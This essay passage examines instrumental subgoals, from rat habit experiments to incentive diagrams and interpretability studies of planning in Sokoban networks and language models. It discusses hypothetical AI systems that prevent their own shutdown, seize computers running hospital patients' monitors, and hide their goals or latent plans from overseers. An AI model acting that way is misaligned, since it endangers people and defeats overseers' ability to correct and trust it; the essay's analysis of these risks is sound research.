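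In a further experiment, all the rats had the injection straight after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Those rats performed the first action less, although they had tasted the sugar water without performing either action. They had to discover that the drink was now unpleasant, but unlike the cacher, they didn't have to repeat the whole sequence and be disappointed. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on a value for the drink that the rat updates only by tasting it.

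### Why a brain might use both

Daw and colleagues explain these results by supposing that the brain contains both a planner and a cacher, which estimate the same quantity. Q(s, a) is the probability of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The maximum is the value of the best action available in s′. At the end of a trial, Q is the probability that the final state is rewarding. If pressing the lever produces a pellet 90% of the time and the rat always collects it, the press is worth 0.9. If the rat then stops wanting pellets, the planner recalculates the value as 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the cacher still stores 0.9.

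In their model, each system also estimates how uncertain its answer is, and the brain uses the more certain answer. The planner has the advantage early on because it can apply each new experience to the whole task immediately, whereas the cacher needs repeated trips to pass information back to earlier actions. But planning is laborious, and every extra step adds error. After long training, the cacher's answers can therefore become more certain than the planner's for actions further from the reward.

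In simulations, the model reproduced the change from planning to habit in lever pressing, along with two exceptions. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods keep responding to the food's value, because they have less experience with each action, which makes the cacher's estimates less certain. Going to the food tray also stays sensitive to the food's value after long training, since it is only one step from the reward, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence for this exception less persuasive. They designed the model to fit the overall pattern rather than exact response rates, so the simulations show that comparing uncertainties could explain the results, but not that brains actually do it.

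Uncertainty is probably not the only thing that determines when an agent re-examines a stored subgoal. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which the rewards on some trials were five times as large. People planned more on those trials, although larger rewards don't make planning or habit more accurate. They did so only in a version of the task where planning earned more. This suggests that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits. An agent that works this way should re-examine its stored subgoals when a lot is at stake and act on outdated ones mainly when little is.

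A planner can also correct stored values without acting. In another experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, people learned that action A paid better than action B. Then, starting from the second step, they learned that A led to a worse place than B. When they chose between A and B again, they shifted towards B, and the shift was larger after a short rest. Distracting them while they made this choice didn't reduce the shift, which suggests that they had already updated their stored values and weren't planning at that moment. If the cacher had a map and spare time at night, it could likewise imagine four trips to the workshop and take the corridor on the first morning.

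### Choosing goals by habit and pursuing them by planning

A pure cacher stores actions that have worked, so an obstacle as simple as a new lock may defeat it. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, studied a more capable kind of agent, which uses stored values to choose a goal and then plans how to reach it. A journalist, for example, may know from experience that interviews are worth getting and not reconsider this every morning, but still need very different plans to interview a president one day and a dissident the next.

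In one of the experiments, described by Kool and colleagues, people chose between two of four possible actions on each trial. Each action usually led to either a blue or a red state (blue for actions 1 and 3), but all four had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Suppose someone chose action 1, landed in green and received a good reward. A planner would learn nothing from this about which action to choose next, since all four are equally likely to lead to green. A cacher that stored values only for actions would become more likely to repeat action 1, but not to choose action 3. But a reward in the green state also affected how often people chose action 3. They seem to have credited the reward to the goal of reaching blue, even though they hadn't reached it.

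Habits could come from stored values or from planning with memorized sequences of actions. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, separated these explanations in a pair of experiments and found that people use both stored values and memorized sequences.

It is less clear how rigid such goal habits are. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to judge the colour, shape or direction of moving dots, with a symbol on each trial indicating which rule to follow. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time for one of the three rules and 15% for the other two. People became faster and more accurate on the frequently rewarded rule, and stayed so after being told that the rewards had ended. However, they weren't reliably worse at switching to the other rules. The experiment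 shows that reward makes a goal easier to carry out for some time afterwards. Because the symbol told people which rule to follow, the results don't show whether they would keep choosing that goal freely.

A goal chosen by habit could matter more to the convergence argument than a habitual action. If an agent has stored "get more computers" as a goal and plans how to achieve it, it may find new ways around each obstacle without checking whether it still needs computers. It would look like a planner to anyone who watched only how it got the computers.

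Planning a few steps ahead doesn't always expose an outdated value. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found that people plan part of the way and use stored values for the rest, and that they plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure. The robot at the junction worked like this when it looked three steps ahead and gave the key a value of 15. If someone empties the chest, the robot will still go for the key, because its search stops short of the chest.

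### When a means becomes an end

The cacher goes to the workshop because it overestimates the prizes it will get. A planner might instead value being in the workshop for its own sake, at 6. After we empty room B, this planner knows the room is empty but still goes to the workshop every morning, because 6 + 0 is more than 4. It would even give up as much as 2 in value to get in. More experience won't change this, because the planner isn't mistaken about its own preferences.

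This planner stores no conclusions about means and recomputes every action. An independently valued subgoal has therefore become part of what the agent ultimately wants and is not just a long-lasting stored subgoal. This gives the agent a reason to protect it, as the sophisticated enumerator had a reason to protect its goal of reaching room B. The cacher has no such reason to protect an outdated estimate.

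*Subgoal Stomp*, an online article, uses Yudkowsky's term for what happens when a subgoal replaces the goal it served. It gives the example of someone who sets out to get rich in order to live better but, after years of hard work, cares only about money and takes little pleasure in what it buys. This person differs from someone who merely works out of habit. If both realized they would never spend another penny of what they earn, only the one who cares about money itself would still have a reason to work for it.

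The article also applies the name to a mistake by designers. Someone who values happiness might instruct a machine to maximize smiles, and the machine might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A manager who wants good software might pay staff a bonus for every bug they fix, and the staff might create bugs that are easy to fix. In both cases the machine or the staff pursue the goal they were given, and only the designer or manager has confused a means with an end.

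A capable agent will usually protect its final goal, so if a subgoal replaces that goal, the cause is probably a fault or a process outside the agent's control. Natural selection was such a process for humans, and it left them curious even about things that will never help them survive or reproduce.

An agent without curiosity would calculate what a fact is worth. If a report has a 10% chance of describing a method that yields 50 more paperclips, reading it is worth 5 paperclips to a paperclip maximizer, minus the number it could have made in that time. A report that couldn't change any of the agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, however interesting people might find it.

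Arbital attributes human curiosity partly to the order in which our abilities evolved. Our ancestors learned by repeating what had been rewarded long before they could reason about distant consequences. A creature that can't calculate the value of information benefits from wanting to find things out. When its descendants learned to calculate that value, they already had the desire. Arbital says that some ways of developing AI might similarly produce systems that value a convergent means separately from the goals it serves.

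### Reward without reasoning

Training can also make a system favour convergent means without any reasoning about ends. Suppose we train a robot on many tasks with spare batteries nearby. Fetching a battery earns 3 points in the 80% of tasks that are long and loses 1 point in the 20% that are short. The average gain is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 points, so training strengthens the habit. If the robot stores a single value for fetching a battery, it will fetch one before every task, while a planner that can see each task's length will skip the battery before short ones.

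The robot needn't know what a battery is for, or that it runs on electricity. The argument instead needs four assumptions about its training:

- The robot sometimes fetches a battery, by accident or for some other reason.
- Fetching one usually leads to more reward than not fetching one.
- The learning method strengthens the tendency to fetch batteries, rather than something else the robot did around the same time.
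- The tendency carries over to situations outside training.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument supports only the second assumption. If something helps with most goals, it will probably earn more reward in most tasks where the robot can get it. But they assume an agent that recognizes what would help and acts accordingly, so their argument doesn't establish the other three assumptions. Those need a separate argument about training, though both arguments rely on the same facts about what is useful.

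The two arguments also make different predictions. A robot that never had a chance to prevent a shutdown during training was never rewarded for doing so. The original argument still predicts that a capable planner will prevent a shutdown the first time it understands that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal. The training argument predicts that a robot may keep collecting batteries even in a building where it can plug itself in anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers training as well as planning, but it compares the results of different reward functions and doesn't show whether a habit will last once the reward stops.

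Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that the training of present AI systems rewards anything like a desire for power. Animals had to compete for resources, which favoured those that wanted to dominate. Developers and users instead select AI systems for being useful, which Heylighen thinks makes them submissive and even sycophantic. This is a good reason not to expect training to reproduce animal rivalry, but a weaker reason to rule out habits of acquisition, because selecting for usefulness can also reward those. If an assistant completes more long tasks after obtaining extra computing time or wider access to files, training it to complete tasks may reinforce those steps unless the training also penalizes them.

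### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

If a subgoal keeps its connection to the end it serves, that connection can also restrain the agent. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a cook who won't wreck the oven while fetching cocoa, because the cake still needs baking. Its next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success and is making a cake for a customer. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or ruin tools that any future dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put any leftover eggs back where the others will look for them.

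This changes how the chef treats convergent means such as clean plates, counter space and money, which help with almost everything in the restaurant. A chef who wanted only this one cake might grab them all, but one who bakes it for the restaurant's sake will leave them available to the others and may even wipe down a counter for them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior captures much of what researchers call corrigibility, which includes letting people understand, correct and shut down a system.

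They also suggest that an AI might not need a final goal at all. If most goals depend on the same few resources and conditions, then an agent that leaves those alone will avoid interfering with most people's plans. All of that agent's goals would be instrumental, like the chef's cake.

One commenter on the essay objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and saw no reason for an agent to respect others who want something else. Such an agent might well turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. A defender of the idea replied that each subgoal comes with constraints against spoiling other subgoals. If similar constraints appear for many different final goals, an agent could follow them without knowing which final goal they serve. It might still build many batteries, but it would leave them easy for others to use.

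Another commenter observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. This seems to me the most damaging point, because what counts as interference depends on whose plans the agent considers. Humans may need clean air and quiet, which are of little use in a world full of machines.

Other commenters questioned whether the constraints would work. Strict constraints might paralyse an agent, while loose ones would leave loopholes. An unsupervised agent would also have nobody to ask in doubtful cases. Sometimes the shared goal requires ruining other subgoals, as when a head chef closes the restaurant for renovation and sends the other chefs home without work. An agent at war may also have a reason to spoil its enemy's plans. One commenter offered a simpler explanation of the cake example. The cook may spare the oven because the cake requires several things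 at once and none is important enough to override the rest, not because instrumental goals are a special kind of goal.

Wentworth and Lorell are right that an end limits how an agent pursues a considered subgoal, provided the agent keeps the connection between the two in view. But a stored subgoal can lose those limits, as happened when the hospital's AI system took the computers running the patients' monitors. And if a chef comes to value eggs for their own sake, the shared end no longer limits how many the chef takes.

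### Many values instead of one

Heylighen makes a more basic objection to the convergence argument. He argues that it assumes a single goal determines everything an agent does, and that intelligent creatures don't work this way. Evolution gave them many *vicarious selectors*, inner mechanisms that reject bad options before natural selection does. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. Hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment each respond to different things, and no mechanism adds them up into a single score.

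These values often conflict. A hungry person eats freely and later remembers wanting to lose weight, and an animal approaching food may flee when a twig cracks. Heylighen considers this conflict an advantage because each value keeps the others from going to extremes. He thinks large language models have a simple version of this, because they learn from texts by people with many different values.

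Having many values weakens the prediction that an agent will pursue one means without limit. If an agent also cares about honesty, and about the people whose computers it could take, it has reasons not to take them that a pure paperclip maximizer would lack. But it still has reasons to pursue convergent means. Someone who wants to travel, support a family and collect paintings has three uses for money, and staying alive helps with all of them. The convergence argument assumes that an agent's choices respond to what would serve its values, but it doesn't assume that the agent has only one value. The theorems that assume a single utility function apply less directly if the agent's values conflict too much to form a consistent ranking.

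Heylighen also argues that a single-minded maximizer would be impossible to build. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a chess game has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities, so no computer could examine every obstacle to making paperclips and every way of removing it. Language models avoid the problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, and Heylighen thinks no such model would propose making paperclips out of people.

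This argument is strong against an agent that tries to eliminate every conceivable obstacle, but much weaker against one that deals with the few it notices. Chess programs beat the best humans without examining every possible sequence of moves, and the coffee robot needs to think only a step or two ahead to see why its off switch matters.

Choosing plausible steps may even lead to convergent means. People often write about raising money, gaining permissions and keeping equipment running, so these are plausible early steps in almost any ambitious plan. A system that learned from such texts could propose them without maximizing anything or working out whether the particular plan needs them. The same texts contain the limits people place on such steps, and Heylighen expects a model to learn both the steps and the limits. Its behavior would then depend on which has more influence when they conflict.

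## How to tell whether a system has a subgoal

A system that begins every plan by raising money may have worked out that the money will help, or it may only have learned that plans usually begin this way. Whether it has the subgoal of raising money in both cases depends on what a system must contain to have a subgoal. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, using a chess program as one example.

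### The queen that comes out early

In *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent predict that they will be able to chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program explicitly states this rule. The habit emerges from how the program processes the many other things it does represent explicitly.

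Suppose a chess program scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the open reaches more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out. The code may contain no rule about the queen, but we could still stop this behavior by giving less weight to the squares the queen can reach.

Dennett thinks we can credit a system with a belief or desire if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to that belief or desire. His essay reviewed a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner "language of thought". For Fodor, anyone who really has a belief or desire stands in some relation to an inner representation with that content. Fodor later replied that a thinker needn't represent the rules its thinking follows, but must represent the thoughts that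 occur along the way. On this view, "get the queen out early" describes how the program works rather than a thought it has. But if the program reasoned that the queen should come out and that it must therefore move a pawn first, it would need to represent the aim of getting the queen out.

Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, discusses this objection to Fodor and its converse, that a system might explicitly represent something without having the attitude. For example, a sentence could be stored in a system's memory without ever affecting what the system does.

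The two views disagree about the agents that entered the workshop on their way to room B. Dennett could credit the enumerator, the backward reasoner and the table follower with the subgoal of entering the workshop, if this helps us predict what they do. Fodor would credit only the backward reasoner, because the others never represent being in the workshop as something to bring about.

Which view is more useful depends on what we want to know. To predict whether a robot will resist being switched off, we need a pattern in its behaviour that will hold in new situations, and Dennett's standard is enough. To find the robot's subgoal of staying on and delete it before the robot acts, we need the robot to contain a representation of that subgoal, and the chess program suggests that it may not contain one.

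### Incentives on a diagram

One can also define instrumental goals by cause and effect, without settling what a system represents. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision and at least one other is its utility. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision can change its expected utility through that variable. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

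Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. An emotional user's clicks might be easier to predict, for instance. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because no arrow leads from its decision to them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

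*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines a related idea, the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is only a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

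We can apply both definitions to Russell's coffee robot, which has a button that switches off the human. Let's add a buzzer that sounds whenever the robot presses the button:

press the button → human is off → robot stays on → coffee arrives

press the button → buzzer sounds

As before, the coffee arrives with probability 1 if the robot presses the button and 0.99 if it doesn't. The robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise.

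To apply Everitt and colleagues' definition, we suppose that the robot presses the button but is only as likely to stay on as if it had left the button alone. Expected utility falls from 1 to 0.99, so the robot has an incentive to control whether it stays on. If we do the same with the buzzer, expected utility remains 1, so the robot has no incentive to control the buzzer.

To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, we suppose that the robot will stay on no matter what it does. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1, the same as pressing it, so the robot intends to stay on. By the same reasoning, it also intends to switch off the human. But if we suppose instead that the buzzer will sound no matter what the robot does, leaving the button alone is still worth only 0.99, so the robot doesn't intend to sound the buzzer.

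Ward and colleagues refine the definition in two ways. First, they allow for an agent that acts for several reasons at once, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good if that action brought about all of them. Second, they count an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's action affects whether it happens. The robot intends to stay on only in the 1% of cases where the human would have switched it off, since in the other 99% it would have stayed on anyway.

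A path on the diagram shows that staying on can matter to the robot's choice, but not what the robot should do about it. In the earlier variant where pressing the button might break the robot, the diagram has the same arrows, but the robot should leave the button alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

### What the definitions leave open

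Everitt and colleagues' definition depends on the environment and on the best available policies, so it applies equally to any agent that follows such a policy. Ward and colleagues' main definition depends on what the agent believes and values, but not on whether it represents the means as a subgoal. If the side door also led into the workshop, the enumerator and the backward reasoner would both find it just as good as the workshop door. Both therefore intend to be in the workshop by this definition, although only the backward reasoner represents being there as a subgoal.

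The definition also doesn't separate means from ends. The planner that values being in the workshop for its own sake would also find the side door just as good. To tell it apart from the others, we would have to empty room B and see whether it still went to the workshop.

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They proved that this version agrees with the main one if the agent does as well as possible whichever outcome is guaranteed, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. The table follower isn't such an agent. Its table stays the same whichever outcome we guarantee, so by the behavioural version it doesn't intend anything.

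The behavioural version can still show that we were wrong about what an agent wants. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left and the coin is normally at the far right. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent kept running to the right-hand end, so the goal of getting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change its route.

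Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. After the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

The test can mislead in another case. GPT-4 translated a French text explaining how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the test, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both explanations, the sentence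 changed more than the one fact it was supposed to guarantee. Tests of language models generally have this problem because we usually have to state the guarantee in words, and the words can have other effects.

### Plans inside a box-pushing network

Examining a network directly can provide evidence beyond what its behaviour shows. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or planning method. It keeps an internal state from one move to the next and updates it three times before each move.

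Bush and colleagues suspected that, for each square, the network represents whether a box will leave it and in which direction, and how the player will next arrive there. They tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict such facts from a network's internal activity. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board alone, so the network had evidently computed much of the answer.

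When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

A probe can show that a network contains information about a route, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. They counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions:

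| What the researchers redirected | Layer of the network | Success using probes | Success using random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between directions. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the player. But the probes' directions did much better in nearly every case, which is good evidence that the network acts on these representations.

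In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar Sokoban network in more detail. They found that parts of its internal state, called channels, directly represent future moves, so reading the plan doesn't require a probe. They argue that earlier probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the network in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for changes made using a probe.

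In their most relevant experiment, they repeatedly erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore depends heavily on plans it keeps between moves and doesn't just recompute them from the board. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some channels hold the second box's move until the first box has passed.

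This resembles Bratman's stored intentions more than the cacher's outdated values. The network keeps a planned push because it is still part of a route to a target. Bush and colleagues found examples of the network adapting its plan when walls appeared or disappeared. Neither experiment shows a network that still values a push that is no longer useful.

The same network's preference for shorter routes resembles Dennett's queen example. Its training did penalize every extra step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity representing a route doesn't weaken as the route gets longer. The network extends each possible route a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the alternatives. A search for a stored preference for short routes would not find one, even though the preference is real enough to predict what the network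 will do.

### Words chosen in advance

Language models can look ahead, even though they write one word or part of a word at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that it represented "rabbit" in advance, though they had guessed that it was writing word by word without much forethought. Changing this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

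Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define unwritten planning. To plan in their sense, a model must represent a future word or idea, and that representation must cause the model both to produce the word or idea and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model may represent "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas", but this isn't planning if the model would have written "is" next anyway.

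They tested the definition on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the model is going to produce "accountant" after it. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-3, they found internal features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely. Removing these features made the model worse at producing "an", while strengthening them helped models that had produced the wrong article. The smallest versions always produced "a".

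Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when other models wrote couplets. These models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but it seldom influenced the words leading up to it. The results for Claude therefore don't apply to every model that can rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give an especially clear example of a model that contains information without using it. They trained probes on three families of open models to predict the word that would end the second line of a couplet. In the largest model of each family, the probes could recover information about the rhyme at the line break, just before the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of the second lines to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

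The Qwen and Llama models could still rhyme because they kept using information from the last word of the first line. Replacing the activity at that word did change their rhymes. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had also found, using a different way of altering activity, that most open models rely on that word. Gemma instead transfers the information to the line break and uses it from there. The test used only five pairs of first lines, so the 63% has a wide 95% interval, from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is much larger than this uncertainty.

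### Subgoals that a controller can switch on

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked inside similar networks for something like options, the reusable courses of action described earlier. They trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The training data included the agents' observations and actions but did not label their destinations. Probes could still identify an agent's current destination from a network's activity, and became more accurate as the agent approached it.

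The researchers then trained a small controller for each destination. When they applied a controller to the middle of the network, the network headed for that destination itself instead of only predicting other agents. By switching controllers on in the right order, they could make it complete longer tasks than any in its training. Probes worked from the middle of the network to its end, but the controllers worked best in the middle, so the places where a researcher can read a subgoal are not always the best places to change one.

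Kobayashi and colleagues also built a larger controller that learned, without labels, which small controllers to apply and when to switch between them. It switched almost exactly when the agents changed destination. Reinforcement learning on the larger controller's choices then solved tasks where ordinary training failed because the original network almost never completed them by chance.

The results show that a network trained only to predict actions can contain most of what it needs to pursue a subgoal, but not that it has subgoals of its own. The network represented a guess about where some other agent was going, and the added controller decided when to stop one course of action and start another. More generally, adding activity to a network shows what that activity can make it do, but removing existing activity, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, is better evidence of what the network normally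 relies on.

### Subgoals in writing

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make a subgoal much easier to find. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and to write down its reasoning. They explained that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and asked the user about a fruit that monkeys like. After the user mentioned a monkey, GPT-4 wrote that this step was complete and turned to "banana".

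The behaviour changed when the written step was complete, which is reasonably good evidence of a considered subgoal. It is weak evidence that GPT-4 would find such subgoals unprompted, because the instructions practically supplied this one.

A written subgoal can also work as a stored one. A model's earlier text is part of the input for what it writes next, so a line such as "get more computers" can influence what it does many steps later. To check whether the model uses the line, we could edit it and see if the behaviour changes. If we replaced "monkey" with "parrot" in GPT-4's reasoning and it still hinted at monkeys, it would probably be relying on the instructions or on something it hadn't written down.

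The absence of a written subgoal is much weaker evidence about whether a system has a subgoal. Recent models solve hard problems without visible steps, and the Qwen model that planned to say "accountant" chose "an" without writing a plan. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text.

### Why a shared subgoal hides the final goal

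If a subgoal we find is a convergent means, it will tell us little about the final goal it serves, because agents with many other goals would have it too. When an agent enters the workshop, we learn that it isn't heading for room D, but not whether it wants A, B or C.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new system has a harmful final goal. If harmful and harmless systems are equally likely to buy computers, seeing it buy some leaves our estimate at 10%. If 90% of harmful systems would buy them but only 45% of harmless ones would, our estimate rises to about 18%. Finding "get more computers" in the system's internal activity would be no more informative than seeing the purchase, unless we could also find what the computers were for.

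The more widely useful a means is, the less it reveals about an agent's goal. An agent that buys a kiln probably plans to fire pottery, but one that saves money could be saving for almost anything. An agent with an ambitious goal may spend most of its time acquiring widely useful means such as money, knowledge and computing power, so that it looks like many harmless agents until near the end. If it also wants to hide its goal, it can choose whichever methods its overseers would accept from a harmless agent.

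An agent is less likely to damage something it cares about, so what it is willing to damage can help reveal its final goal. Stored subgoals make this inference harder. The hospital's AI system, for example, took the computers running the patients' monitors because it planned from a stored subgoal, not because it didn't care about the patients.

We could also apply Ward and colleagues' test to the possible final goals. Suppose we convinced the hospital's system that every patient would get the best possible care whatever it did. If it kept buying computers, it would either want them for something else or be acting on a stored subgoal. If it stopped, it might have wanted them only for the patients, or it might have recognized the test and stopped to look harmless.
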